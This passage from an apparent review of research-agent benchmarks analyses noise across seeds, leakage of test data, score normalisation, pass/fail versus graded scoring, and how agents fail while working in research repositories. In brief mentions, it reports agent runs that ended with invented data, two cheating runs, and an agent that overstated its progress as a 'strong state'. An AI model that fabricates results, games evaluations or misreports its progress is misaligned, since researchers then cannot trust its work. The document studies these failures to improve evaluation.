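These figures are only a rough guide to real agents, because many changes make a model worse and variants that share a seed may share some of its luck. The baseline can also be lucky. If it is the best of ten training runs and the agent submits the best of ten runs of the same method, the agent will win half the time.

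DeltaML-Bench counts any valid gain as a success, so small differences matter. On one task that uses Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, Claude Sonnet 4 in the search-based scaffold succeeded in three of its four six-hour runs, with an average gain of about 0.11% per success. For a classifier with 90% accuracy, that would be 0.1 points, a third of the standard deviation in the example above. Moukpe and colleagues give error bars for their comparison of scaffolds, but these show variation between tasks, and they note that the bars do not estimate the uncertainty from seeds.

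Luck can also affect the measurement. A lucky training run may produce a model that really is better on new data, even though the method behind it is no better. But if a model scores higher only because it happens to suit the questions in a small test, neither the model nor the method is better. The OpenR1 task in AI4AI-Bench has 175 programming problems, and the evaluator samples ten programs from the model for each. Of the two configurations that beat the baseline, the weaker one scored 0.128 against the baseline's 0.127, a difference of about two passing programs out of 1,750.

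### A valid run that depends on one checkpoint

Moukpe and colleagues describe one successful run in detail. The task is to predict whether drugs in the ClinTox dataset are toxic in people, and the published baseline has an AUC of 0.97. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen toxic drug a higher toxicity score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4, in the search-based scaffold, read the existing notebook, wrote a new training program and finished in nine minutes. Its log has an entry for every fifth epoch (pass through the training data).

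| Epoch | Training loss | Logged AUC | Above 0.97? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1519 | 0.9947 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.0432 | 0.9858 | Yes |
| 15 | 0.0301 | 0.9698 | No |
| 20 | 0.0242 | 0.9411 | No |
| 25 | 0.0242 | 0.9713 | Yes |
| 30 | 0.0335 | 0.9417 | No |

The agent's model beats the baseline at epoch 5 but falls below it at epoch 30. Part of the decline is probably overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training examples that don't hold for others. But the AUC is also very noisy. It rose by 0.030 between epochs 20 and 25 even though the training loss did not change, and that rise is larger than the best entry's 0.025 lead over the baseline. The six entries average 0.967, just below the baseline.

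Picking an early epoch is legitimate if the researcher uses the right data, usually a validation set for choosing the epoch and a separate test set for measuring the chosen model once. The scores in the log are labeled "Val AUC", but the audit found that the AUC came from test-set predictions. Moukpe and colleagues do not say whether the validation and test sets were separate groups of drugs, how the agent divided the data, or which epoch's model it submitted.

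Their table of average scores narrows down the last of these. No AUC can exceed 1, so no run can gain more than 3.093% over a baseline of 0.97. The four six-hour runs with this model and scaffold gained 2.957% on average. Even if the other three were perfect, this run must have gained at least

$$4 \times 2.957 - 3 \times 3.093 \approx 2.55\%$$

which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.9947. The model from epoch 30 therefore can't have produced the counted score. The lower limit also matches the best entry in the log, so the counted score may simply be that entry, with near-perfect scores in the other three runs.

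The win is fair if the agent used separate groups of drugs to choose the epoch and to compute the score. If it used the same drugs for both, the score is too high by an unknown amount. The audit does not show which it did. It confirmed that the agent loaded the real data, built a model with 3.59 million parameters and updated it over more than 600 batches. These checks are good evidence against invented results, which a later section covers, but a real training run can still end with a biased choice of checkpoint.

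### Repeating the experiment

The obvious remedy is to train each method several times and compare the averages. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and each method gets $k$ training runs, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

If a method's score varies between training runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.3$ points, a gain of 0.3 points is twice its standard error after eight runs of each method. A gain of 0.1 points needs 72 runs of each method to reach the same ratio. If each run takes twelve hours on one GPU, eight runs of one method take 96 hours of GPU time.

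Lyu and colleagues average MLS-Bench results over several seeds only for tasks where the scores vary a lot. Running all 140 tasks takes 704.7 hours on an H100, so they also offer a 30-task version that takes 99.2 hours.

They fix the seeds, which makes the results reproducible, but the agent then tests its ideas on the same seeds that decide its score. It can also choose among up to three test results, so the score still reflects some selection. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend varying as many sources of chance as possible, including the data sample. They found that this brings a low-compute estimate closer to the ideal one, while using 1/51 of the compute the ideal one needs.

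More seeds do not help if the method only suits one dataset, so each MLS-Bench task has at least three settings. Lyu and colleagues tested two automated search programs with access to only two of these settings. One program evolves a population of solutions, and the other keeps training the language model on the results of its own experiments. Both maintained or raised their scores in the visible settings, but their scores fell in the hidden one.

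Ordinary agents, with their three tests, did better. For each task, Lyu and colleagues marked one setting as unlike the others and compared the agent's first proposal with its final submission. For most models, the gap between the unusual setting and the rest narrowed. A few rounds of revision seem to produce changes that carry over across settings, whereas a long search against a narrow score can do harm. Because the two experiments used different procedures, they do not show how long a search can run before it does harm.

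### Keeping the deciding score out of reach

An agent facing a held-out evaluation can still choose a variant that got lucky in development, but that luck usually won't carry over to the held-out score. Suppose an agent writes twenty equally good patches whose development scores differ only by chance. The patch with the highest score should do no better than the others on new workloads.

FrontierCS 2 gives the agent a count of the workloads that met each threshold along with each development score, and the agent must name one patch as final at the end. Mang and colleagues leave this choice to the agent instead of automatically taking the patch with the best development score, because they consider the choice part of a researcher's work. A patch must also succeed on every metric and every held-out workload, which makes a lucky success less likely. Most runs with a higher combined final score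 than the original missed at least one threshold. The drawback is that a patch can fail because of one workload even if most users would prefer it.

AI4AI-Bench retrains every submission from scratch, so a model that happened to turn out well during the agent's four hours does not help the agent's score. Retraining for 29 configurations on the eight tasks that involve training could take up to 2,784 GPU-hours, or 116 days on one GPU. But each configuration gets only one attempt at each task, so a lucky seed in the rerun can still decide the result.

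The evaluator also scores the last three checkpoints of each training run and counts only the best. Choosing a checkpoint by the final metric raises scores, but the evaluator does the same for the baseline, so much of the effect should cancel out. It may not cancel completely, because the agent can change how often its code saves checkpoints, and checkpoints saved further apart may differ more.

Chi and colleagues acknowledge that some of AI4AI-Bench's development scores use part of the final evaluation's data, because a full separate evaluation would take too much of the four hours. In a task on judging which of two chatbot answers is better, the agent can see 512 of the 2,985 final pairs. In the task that averages 72 versions of an image classifier, it can see 2,000 of the 10,000 final images.

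In the second case, the visible images are a fifth of the total, so a one-point gain found only on those images would raise the final accuracy by 0.2 points. One agent built a fast testing program and found a way of combining the models that was 1.45 points more accurate on the visible images than the plain average. If that whole gain were specific to those images, it would add 0.29 points to the final score. The submissions that beat the baseline on this task did so by 0.6 to 1.5 points, so the overlap probably explains only a small part of their success. Separate images would still be a better design. Chi and colleagues separate the data for some tasks, such as one where the agent practises on one set of mathematics problems and the evaluator uses problems from two years of a different competition.

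### Watching visible and hidden progress over a day

Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam* (September 2026) tracks the hidden score throughout a run. The agent works on each of the 29 tasks for 24 hours without internet access and can submit as often as it likes. After each submission, it learns its validation score and the time remaining. Whenever a submission sets a new best validation score, the evaluator also scores it on a sealed test, and the agent never sees the result.

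This gives two curves. The best validation score can only rise, but the hidden score can fall if the agent replaces a good solution with one that merely suits the validation data. The main measure is the average hidden score over the whole period, weighted by time:

$$\text{AUARC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\Delta t_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the hidden score of the agent's current best solution during interval $i$, $\Delta t_i$ is the length of that interval, and $T$ is the total time. An agent whose hidden score is 0.4 for six hours and 0.6 for the other eighteen gets 0.55.

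Bespoke Labs found that the validation and hidden scores diverged somewhat. In one run, where Claude Fable 5.1 was speeding up a language model on ordinary processors, the hidden score dropped at one point while the best validation score improved. But the average hidden score across tasks kept rising through the 24 hours, so the agents were not just fitting the validation data. Models that submitted more often did not get higher hidden scores, and the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.26.

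To compare models, Bespoke Labs calculate the same time-weighted average for the validation scores, $V$, and the hidden scores, $T$, and report a relative gap:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{V - T}{\max(|V|, |T|)}$$

If the validation score $V$ is 0.60 and the hidden test score $T$ is 0.54, the gap, $(V - T)/V$, is 10%. A gap alone does not prove overfitting, since the hidden test may simply be harder. A full pass over the benchmark takes 696 hours for each model, and the builders need separate validation and test data for every task.

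*FML-bench*, which has 18 tasks in research repositories, suggests how large such gaps are. An agent gets 100 steps, each of which ends with a validation score. The benchmark then measures the version with the best validation score once on a hidden test. On a scale where 1 is the full range of the metric, the average test improvement was between 0.13 and 0.19, depending on the agent. The average absolute difference between the validation and test improvements was 0.025 to 0.045, which includes cases where the test score was higher.

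Hidden scores lose some of their value if people keep using them to make choices. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, had one agent repeatedly rewrite the code of another. They kept a rewrite only if it improved results on hidden data. Across three experiments, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites had beaten the current version on the visible scores, so choosing by those scores would have kept them.

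However, the main experiment used the hidden score itself to choose which of 99 proposed rewrites to accept, and seven passed. Srikanth and colleagues warn that one lucky result can make a worse version the starting point for everything that follows, so they tested the agents on four other benchmarks. The final agent did better than the original on all four, but on two it did no better than an earlier version with a lower hidden score.

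One of the rewrites added a rule to guard against lucky results by penalising solutions far from the median of the top candidates. Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on later runs and found that it had never changed the agent's choice, because the penalty left the candidates in the same order.

### Noise in the ranking of agents

The same problem affects comparisons between agents. In *FML-bench*, six agents used the same language model but searched for improvements in different ways. The top agent, which explores a branching tree of ideas, scored 0.193 on average. The runner-up, which makes one change at a time and keeps it only if the validation score rises, averaged 0.192.

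Each agent attempted each task three times, and the results often varied widely. In a task on learning new things without forgetting old ones, the top-ranked agent scored 0.349 on average, with a spread of 0.339 across its three attempts. If that spread is a standard deviation, this task alone gives the agent's average over all 18 tasks a standard error of about 0.011, roughly ten times its lead over the second-place agent.

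Srikanth and colleagues ran four more agents on the same tasks and calculated the standard error from the three sets of attempts. Their human-designed agent scored 0.196 (standard error 0.010), and their best rewritten agent scored 0.199 (standard error 0.011). They conclude that the margins between the leading agents are small relative to this error. The top agents could easily change order in another run.

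Larger differences can be told apart from noise. Srikanth and colleagues' starting agent scored 0.150, with a standard error of 0.009, so the best rewritten version is ahead by more than three standard errors of the difference. FML-bench's adaptive agent, designed after a study of the other six, has a less certain lead. It scored 0.208, which is 0.015 above the best of them. If its standard error is similar to those that Srikanth and colleagues measured, that lead is only about one standard error of the difference.

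FrontierCS 2 has only one run per agent and task. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 58% of its 48 runs, which gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points if the tasks are a random sample of similar problems. Mang and colleagues find that their uncertainty intervals distinguish only agents whose scores are far apart.

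## Putting different improvements on one scale

To rank agents across many tasks, a benchmark has to turn forecasting errors, accuracies and running times into a single number. There are several reasonable ways to do this, and they can give different sizes for the same improvement. Each of the five benchmarks uses a different rule.

| Benchmark | Score for only matching the baseline | What a higher score means |
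|---|---|---|
| DeltaML-Bench | 0% | A larger percentage gain over the published number |
| ResearchGym | 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the task | A result closer to the withheld method's, which scores 1 |
| AI4AI-Bench | 0.1 | Less distance left to the best possible value, which scores 1 |
| MLS-Bench | 0.5 on each metric | A larger lead over the best existing method |
| FrontierCS 2 | Fail | A pass, if the patch beats the original on every metric and workload |

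### Percentage gains

Moukpe and colleagues use the simplest rule in DeltaML-Bench. If a higher metric is better, the score is

$$S = 100 \times \frac{M_{\text{agent}} - M_{\text{baseline}}}{M_{\text{baseline}}}$$

and if a lower one is better, the two terms on top swap places. Negative scores become zero, so an agent that narrowly misses the baseline gets the same score as one whose code never runs.

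The largest possible relative gain depends heavily on the baseline. If a classifier is 99% accurate, an agent that removes every remaining mistake improves accuracy by only 1/99, or about 1%. If the classifier starts at 20%, the agent could improve accuracy by up to 400%.

The score also depends on which metric the original paper reported. Suppose an agent halves a classifier's error rate from 1% to 0.5%. The gain is 50% if the paper reported error rate, but only about 0.5% if it reported accuracy, because the same change raises accuracy from 99% to 99.5%.

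### Ratios to a reference method

In ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues divide the agent's score by that of the withheld method:

$$\text{normalized performance} = \frac{\text{agent's score}}{\text{reference method's score}}$$

A score above 1 means that the agent beat the paper's own method. Scores just below 1 are harder to interpret, because older methods often score in that range too. In the task on learning new categories, the agent's best accuracy in three runs was 80.42%, which gives a score of 0.91 against the withheld method's 88.01%. The agent did worse than the best older method, which reached 86.75% and would score 0.99.

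No single cut-off fixes this. In the reinforcement-learning task, the best older method would score only 0.83, so 0.91 would be a clear improvement there. Garikaparthi and colleagues therefore also report the share of runs that beat the baseline.

A ratio above 1 can also hide a mixed result. On the first of two main metrics for explaining time-series predictions, the agent's best run scored 0.589, well above the withheld method's 0.463. On the second it scored 0.525, below both the withheld method's 0.602 and the best older method's 0.573. The agent's two ratios to the withheld method still average 1.07.

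Using ratios also assumes that a useless result scores zero. When a model has to pick the better of two answers, guessing is right half the time, so a model that has learned nothing would get a ratio of 0.67 against a reference accuracy of 75%.

### Distance to the best possible value

Chi and colleagues avoid some of these problems in AI4AI-Bench by fixing three points for each task: the score of a model that knows nothing about it, the baseline, and the best possible value. These become 0, 0.1 and 1. Between them, the scale is made of two straight lines:

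$$\sigma(x) = \begin{cases} 0.1\,\dfrac{\varphi(x)-\varphi_0}{\varphi_b-\varphi_0} & \text{at or below the baseline} \\[2ex] 0.1 + 0.9\,\dfrac{\varphi(x)-\varphi_b}{\varphi^*-\varphi_b} & \text{above the baseline} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the agent's result, $\varphi$ converts it to a scale on which higher is better, and $\varphi_0$, $\varphi_b$ and $\varphi^*$ are the converted values of the three fixed points. If the metric is accuracy, $\varphi$ leaves the number unchanged. With this conversion, halving a classifier's mistakes earns the same score whether the paper reported accuracy or error.

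Chi and colleagues wanted a score that also separates near misses from complete failures, partly because other researchers might use the benchmark to train agents. An agent that learns from rewards learns little if most of its attempts score zero.

Two submissions show how much the choice of rule matters. One reduced the pruned language model's perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2. The other raised the accuracy of the averaged image classifier from 0.686 to 0.701. Under the percentage rule, the gains are

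$$\frac{53.4-16.2}{53.4} = 69.7\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.701-0.686}{0.686} = 2.2\%$$

On the AI4AI-Bench scale, using the logarithm of perplexity, the scores are

$$0.1+0.9\times\frac{\ln 53.4-\ln 16.2}{\ln 53.4-\ln 1} = 0.370 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1+0.9\times\frac{0.701-0.686}{1-0.686} = 0.143$$

The first gain is about 32 times as large as the second under the percentage rule, and about 6 times as large on the AI4AI-Bench scale when both are measured from the baseline's score of 0.1.

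The logarithm makes equal reductions in uncertainty count equally. A model with a perplexity of 53.4 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 53 equally likely tokens, and each halving of perplexity removes the same amount of uncertainty. On the raw scale, however, the first halving is worth 26.7 points and the second only 13.4, so early progress looks more important than later progress. The pruning submission covers 30% of the distance to the optimum with the logarithm, but would seem to cover 71% without it.

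Scores also depend on the chosen optimum. A perplexity of 1 would mean predicting every token of real text with certainty, which no model can do. If Chi and colleagues had set the optimum at 8, the same submission would have scored about 0.67, and its gain would have been 13 times that of the image classifier. Low scores on this scale, such as the 0.166 average across all configurations, are therefore a poor guide to how much improvement was realistically available.

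The scale is also much steeper above the baseline than below it. In the task on judging chatbot answers, the existing code reaches 74.9. One submission reached 77.1 and scored 0.179, while another fell to 71.6 and scored 0.087. Those two results average 74.35, slightly worse than the existing code, but their scores average 0.133, better than the baseline's 0.1. An agent trying only to maximize its average score would therefore benefit from taking risks. The percentage rule has the same bias, since its scores never fall below zero.

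### Rewarding methods that work in several settings

MLS-Bench has no need for a theoretical optimum on every task, because each task comes with several existing methods. For each metric, Lyu and colleagues give the worst of these a score of 0 and the best a score of 0.5. If the metric has no upper limit, the score is

$$s = \frac{2}{1+e^{-(x-x_{\text{worst}})/\lambda}} - 1, \qquad \lambda = \frac{x_{\text{best}}-x_{\text{worst}}}{\ln 3}$$

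where $x$ is the agent's result. An agent whose lead over the worst method is twice the best method's lead gets 0.8, and one with three times that lead gets 0.93. Larger leads bring the score closer to 1 without reaching it, so one extraordinary result cannot dominate the average.

If the metric does have a limit, such as 100% accuracy, they use a power curve:

$$s = \left(\frac{x-x_{\text{worst}}}{x_{\text{limit}}-x_{\text{worst}}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

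The value of $\gamma$ is chosen so that the best existing method again scores 0.5. Suppose the worst method is 80% accurate and the best is 96%. An agent that reaches 98% makes half as many mistakes as the best method and scores about 0.72. Under the percentage rule, its gain would be 2.1%.

Lyu and colleagues first average the metrics within each of a task's settings, using weights they chose by hand, then take the geometric mean across settings:

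$$S_{\text{task}} = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{K} S_k\right)^{1/K}$$

A method that scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 in three settings has an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.40. Under the geometric mean, it ranks below a method that scores 0.5 in all three, and a zero in any setting makes the whole task score zero. The geometric mean suits a benchmark meant to find methods that generalize, though it can give a low score to a method that is excellent for one kind of data.

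On a scale of 0 to 100, the best existing methods average 42.6, not 50, because different methods lead in different settings.

### What averages hide

Most of the improvement in DeltaML-Bench comes from a few tasks. The five tasks with the largest gains account for between 58.0% and 97.8% of all positive gain, depending on the combination of model, scaffold and time limit. Moukpe and colleagues report that the median task shows no gain in six of the eight combinations, although their results for individual tasks show this in only five.

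GPT-5 in the search-based scaffold, with six hours per run, had the highest average gain, at 10.3%, but its median gain was only about 0.6%. Excluding its five best tasks lowers the average to 3.6% over the remaining 43.

A single run can move these averages. On a task about picking the key moments of a video, GPT-5 succeeded in one of its four six-hour runs. The average gain over the four was 73.2%, so the successful run must have gained about 293%, which accounts for 15% of GPT-5's total gain across 192 runs. For GPT-5 in the standard scaffold, more than half of the six-hour total comes from a task on summarising news articles, discussed in a later section.

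Bounded scales reduce this problem but do not remove it. The AI4AI-Bench configuration with the highest average, 0.288, solved every Sokoban puzzle and got a perfect 1.0 for that task. That score is over a third of its total across ten tasks.

### Requiring every threshold

FrontierCS 2 uses the pass rate as its main score, so a large gain on one task counts no more than a small one on another. Mang and colleagues tested 12 agents, each a different model in the same scaffold, with one run per task. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the 48 tasks (58%), and no other agent passed half. Two of Gemini 4 Argon's runs count as failures because its provider refused them before the agent had submitted a final patch.

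Of the 48 tasks, 16 were not passed by any agent. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the remaining 32, and the other eleven agents together passed only four that it did not.

Mang and colleagues also give each run a final score from 0 to 100 that combines the task's metrics. Most runs that scored higher than the original still failed, and some that scored no higher passed.

The two measures can disagree because the final score lets a gain in one quality offset a loss in another, and the weights are a matter of judgment. One task is about compressing the stored data that a language model uses to keep track of a long text. For each article, the final score is the share of questions the model still answers correctly, multiplied by a factor for speed. That factor is 0.875 for a patch as fast as the original and 0.917 for one that is ten times faster. Someone who needs speed might weight it more heavily.

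#### The capability index

A pass rate treats a patch that misses one threshold by a hair like an empty submission. To use more of the evidence, Mang and colleagues fit a statistical model that estimates the strength of each agent and the difficulty of each task together. The probability that a run beats the original on metric $g$ is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta+u-\beta_g)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the agent's strength, $\beta_g$ is the difficulty of the metric, and $u$ is how far this run lands above or below the agent's usual level. Metrics that every run of a task wins or loses together count as one, which leaves 115 across the 48 tasks. The model also uses the gap between each run's final score and the original's, so a near miss counts for more than a hopeless attempt.

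The FrontierCS Capabilities Index is the estimated strength on a more convenient scale:

$$\text{FCI} = 10\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{Kimi K2.7}})$$

The zero point of the scale is Kimi K2.7, an extra agent used only for this purpose and not included in the main results. A ten-point lead multiplies the odds of beating any given metric by about 2.72. For example, if one agent has a 50% chance, an agent ten points stronger has a 73% chance.

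Claude Opus 5.5 leads the index, followed by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and Step 5 Preview comes last. Ranking the agents by pass rate gives almost the same order. Each task has a difficulty, which is the index value at which an agent would pass it half the time. The median task's difficulty is about equal to the strongest agent's index value, so there is plenty of room for better agents.

The agents are also uneven. In the fit, the standard deviation of $u$ is about 20 index points, so a run that goes moderately well can look like the work of an agent 20 points stronger. With only one run per task, the model can't separate luck from an agent's particular skill at that task.

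### Whether passing or failing is enough

Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) argue in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that pass-or-fail scoring makes benchmarks lose their value too soon, both because a pass or a fail carries very little information and because it gives no credit for exceeding the passing threshold.

Dong and colleagues' main evidence for the second problem comes from ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests whose entries receive a numerical score. On those scores, the ten best models fall into three tiers, or groups that can be reliably distinguished. They then rescored the same runs as passes or failures, using the median human contestant as the threshold. All ten models fell into one tier, and five of them passed 39 of the 40 contests.

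Raising the bar separates the strong models but lumps the weaker ones together. When the bar is the contest winner's result, the newer models split into two tiers, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every contest.

Dong and colleagues propose keeping a strict check for validity and grading the size of the improvement:

$$s = G\times\min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right)$$

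$G$ is 1 if the solution is valid and 0 otherwise. $J$ is the measured quantity, such as running time. $J_{\text{base}}$ is its value for a weak starting solution, and $J_{\text{ref}}$ is its value for a strong reference solution. If the starting solution takes 100 seconds and the reference solution takes 50, an agent's solution that takes 25 seconds scores 2. One that takes 12.5 seconds scores 3, the maximum.

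They derive the logarithm from two requirements. The score should not depend on the unit of measurement, so it can depend only on the ratio $J/J_{\text{base}}$. And if an agent makes a program twice as fast and then three times faster again, the credit for the two steps should add up:

$$f(xy) = f(x)+f(y)$$

The only continuous functions that satisfy this are multiples of the logarithm. A logarithmic score also spreads credit across tasks more evenly than a linear one. With a linear score on ALE-Bench, 5% of the tasks supplied 79% of the total, a concentration similar to DeltaML-Bench's. With the logarithm, the figure was 11%.

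In a smaller experiment, Dong and colleagues reran 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, and printed measurements that the tests normally discard. Three models had statistically tied pass rates. On a task about speeding up a financial calculation, all their runs passed, but Claude Opus 5's median speedup was 10.9 times, compared with 1.3 times for the other two models. The printed measurements also made two cheating runs by a fourth model stand out.

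Graded scores do not always help. On MLE-bench, the graded score separates the top ten agents into three tiers, while medals separate them into four, because some Kaggle metrics have extreme values that add noise. Dong and colleagues conclude that credit for results above the bar is useful mainly when most strong agents already clear it. Much of their evidence comes from ALE-Bench, where they had to estimate some of the models' release dates.

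By that standard, FrontierCS 2 does not need a new score yet, because the best agent fails 42% of its runs and a third of the tasks have no passing run. The more immediate problem is that 48 passes or failures provide little information. Even with the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Dong and colleagues could not separate any two of the top ten agents on the official leaderboard. More runs or tasks would help. The capability index already helps by using individual metrics and margins.

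Counting only wins would discard much more information in AI4AI-Bench. On the pruning task, it would treat the 27 winning configurations as equal, although their perplexities range from 51.0 down to 13.0. Chi and colleagues give them scores from 0.110 to 0.420.

Strict passes have an advantage when a task has several requirements. In the video-generation task, a score that traded speed against quality could have rewarded some of the fast patches that missed the quality limits. The formula from Dong and colleagues could also give these patches zero if the benchmark's builders included the quality limits in the validity check $G$.

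Once a patch meets the requirements, though, the size of the gain can be the most interesting part. Another FrontierCS 2 task concerns private lookups, in which a client reads a database entry without revealing which one. The original server sends back many values that the client rarely needs. Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced them with two checksums, a disk storage technique for rebuilding lost data, and made every reply much smaller. Most agents passed this task, but no other passing patch shrank the replies nearly as much. GPT-6.1 Sol got a slightly higher final score with a far smaller reduction. Mang and colleagues discovered the idea only by reading the patches.

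## Understanding and repairing a research repository

Before an agent can beat a baseline in someone else's repository, it must get the software and data working, find the code that implements the method, understand how the evaluator measures the result, and identify which part of the code limits the result. A final score does not show which of these steps failed, so most of the evidence comes from the logs of individual runs.

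### Where agents get stuck

The code for a method is often scattered, as removing methods from the ResearchGym repositories showed, so an agent must find all the pieces before changing it. There is some evidence that agents do this badly. When Lyu and colleagues widened the region that agents may edit in MLS-Bench, the agents often changed code unrelated to the task, which lowered their scores.

Setting up software and data can take up much of an agent's allotted time. In ResearchGym, where the limit was 12 hours, GPT-5 took 99 minutes on average to make its first attempt at a task's main sub-task. It took more than four hours in the task on explaining time-series predictions, mainly because it had to prepare several datasets and split them for repeated testing. It took only 14 minutes in the reinforcement-learning task, which relies on old and fragile simulation software that Garikaparthi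 and colleagues had installed in advance.

An agent can also do all this work and get no score because it misunderstands what is being measured. Part of the image-and-text task is to find the photograph of a person that matches a written description. In one run, the agent spent 221 minutes on setup and then searched for descriptions that matched photographs instead, so none of those results counted.

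Finding what limits performance can matter more than the choice of method. In the category-learning task, one GPT-5 run was stuck at about 12% of an older method's accuracy. In the sixth hour, the agent fixed a numerical fault in the step that merges a small trained add-on into the main model, and its accuracy rose to 93% of the older method's. The other two runs combined similar techniques but never got past 21%.

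### How much the benchmarks prepare in advance

| Benchmark | What is ready when the run starts | What the agent still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaML-Bench | The paper, the original code and the data | Which code matters, how to repair it, and how to produce a valid measurement |
| ResearchGym | Installed software, working older methods and a grading script | How to prepare the remaining data and fit a new method into the repository |
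| MLS-Bench | A marked region to edit, full code for the existing methods and a fixed evaluator | What to write in the region |
| FrontierCS 2 | A repository that still names and calls the missing functions | What the missing code did and how to do it better |

Moukpe and colleagues left the DeltaML-Bench repositories untidy to resemble the conditions researchers face. They had already screened out repositories in which workers could not start training, so the remaining 48 are not the worst cases. Even so, in a task on predicting the properties of molecules, Claude Sonnet 4 ran into missing software packages and mismatched data shapes. It eventually found that loading PyTorch, a standard library for training neural networks, made the program hang. The run ended with invented data, which a later section covers.

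Moukpe and colleagues contrast this with the drug-toxicity run described earlier, in which the same model read the existing code first and needed only two versions of its program. But that repository was also much easier to understand, because it held little more than one notebook and a data file.

### GPT-5's results in ResearchGym

In ResearchGym's main experiment, GPT-5 worked in a simple scaffold that runs one tool call after another. It had three runs on each of the five tasks, with 12 hours and $10 in model fees per run. It could search the web, but Garikaparthi and colleagues blocked 160 addresses related to the five papers. The table shows one main metric per task, and higher is always better.

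| Task | Best older method | GPT-5, average of three runs | GPT-5, best run | Withheld method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new categories | 86.75 | 30.75 | 80.42 | 88.01 |
| Materials-science text | 84.40 | 13.95 | 41.85 | 85.35 |
| Matching images with text | 60.65 | 37.42 | 58.95 | 63.35 |
| Explaining time-series predictions | 0.448 | 0.329 | 0.589 | 0.463 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,395 | 580 | 1,407 | 4,102 |

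GPT-5 beat the best older method in 1 of the 15 runs (6.7%) and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. About 85% of its tool calls ran without errors, so it could operate the environment, but it seldom finished a whole set of experiments.

Some of the averages are low because missing results count as zero. In the materials-science task, each run finished only one of the two datasets in the main sub-task. Each run scored above 80 on the dataset it finished; an older method scored 80.9 on one dataset and 86.1 on the other. The task's low average of 13.95 therefore comes more from unfinished work than from bad methods.

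The one win came in the time-series task. A model classifies people's activities from sensor readings, and the agent has to identify the readings that led to each classification. A standard technique, integrated gradients, moves gradually from a neutral input $x'$ to the real input $x$ and adds up how strongly each reading $x_i$ affects the model's output $F$ along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

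The evaluator replaces the readings that the explanation ranks as important, once with average values and once with zeros, and measures how much the prediction changes each time. For $F$, the agent used the probability of the predicted class in the first test and that class's lead over the next-highest-scoring class in the second. It also smoothed the results and discarded negative contributions. This was a clever use of what it knew about the measurement, but it gives two explanations per prediction, which a researcher who wants only one might find awkward.

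Setup took almost five hours. The run's score on the first test then fell from 0.231 to 0.054 before rising to 0.589 in the ninth hour, beating the authors' own method. Garikaparthi and colleagues report an 11.5% improvement, which matches the average of a 31% gain over the best older method on the first test and an 8% loss on the second. The run finished only one of the task's seven datasets.

### Giving the agent the idea

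GPT-5 might have failed because it lacked good ideas or because it could not carry them out. To find out which, Garikaparthi and colleagues gave it a short description of the withheld method's core idea, without code or settings. If poor ideas were the main problem, the hint should have helped a lot.

None of the hinted runs beat the best older method on its main sub-task. In the category-learning task, the agent followed the hint closely and reached 78.52% accuracy, slightly below its best run without the hint. In the materials-science task, the agent replaced the suggested neural detector with a simpler scheme that adds technical terms to the vocabulary. It finished both datasets this time, but its scores were well below those of the older methods.

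The time-series run failed for a more trivial reason. The agent implemented something very close to the paper's method and got valid results on all five splits of the data, but it saved them in a folder structure that the grading script did not accept. Even if the script had accepted them, the results would have fallen short of the best older method.

The reinforcement-learning task produced the worst failure. In this task, a program learns to control simulated robots from a store of past experience, called a replay buffer. The withheld method trains a generator to add artificial experience of the most useful kind. This idea was better but also more complicated, which gave the agent more ways to fail. The agent described it correctly in its plan, but its generator had produced no artificial examples at any checkpoint in the log. The average return was 71, compared with 580 in the runs without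 a hint.

Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that execution limits the agent more than ideas do. The replay-buffer run supports them, but they report only one hinted GPT-5 run per task, five in all. If a win requires a good idea, then

$$P(\text{win}) = P(\text{good idea}) \times P(\text{win} \mid \text{good idea})$$

The hint brings the first factor close to 1, so we can estimate the second factor from the hinted runs. If that probability were the same in every task and as high as 45%, there would still be a 5% chance of five failures in a row.

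The hint may also have helped more than the lack of wins suggests. The hinted runs completed 56.2% of sub-tasks, about twice the usual share. Their average ratio to the withheld methods' scores rose from 0.39 to 0.53, even though the rejected time-series results counted as zero. In their notes on the category-learning task, Garikaparthi and colleagues name ideas as the main bottleneck, since the runs without a hint all settled on similar methods. The experiment shows fairly convincingly that a good idea was not enough for GPT-5, but it can't show whether a lack of good ideas or difficulty carrying them out limited the model more.

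### Waiting for jobs that had stopped

Some execution failures had little to do with the difficulty of the method. In the hinted replay-buffer run, a training job stalled and its log kept showing the same line, but the agent checked on it for more than 55 messages as if it were running normally. The agent lost only about ten minutes this way. Much later in the run, it described its program as being in a "strong state" when the average return was about 17.

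A run with Claude Opus 4.5 in the Claude Code scaffold lost far more time. The training program crashed, and its log file stopped growing at 12:57 p.m. The agent checked the file at least six times that evening and noted that the time stamp was stuck, but it took a rise in memory use as a sign of progress.

Another agent, which got a final score of zero, made the opposite mistake. It started three jobs at once, saw that their logs were empty, and cancelled all three after 52 minutes, before they finished.

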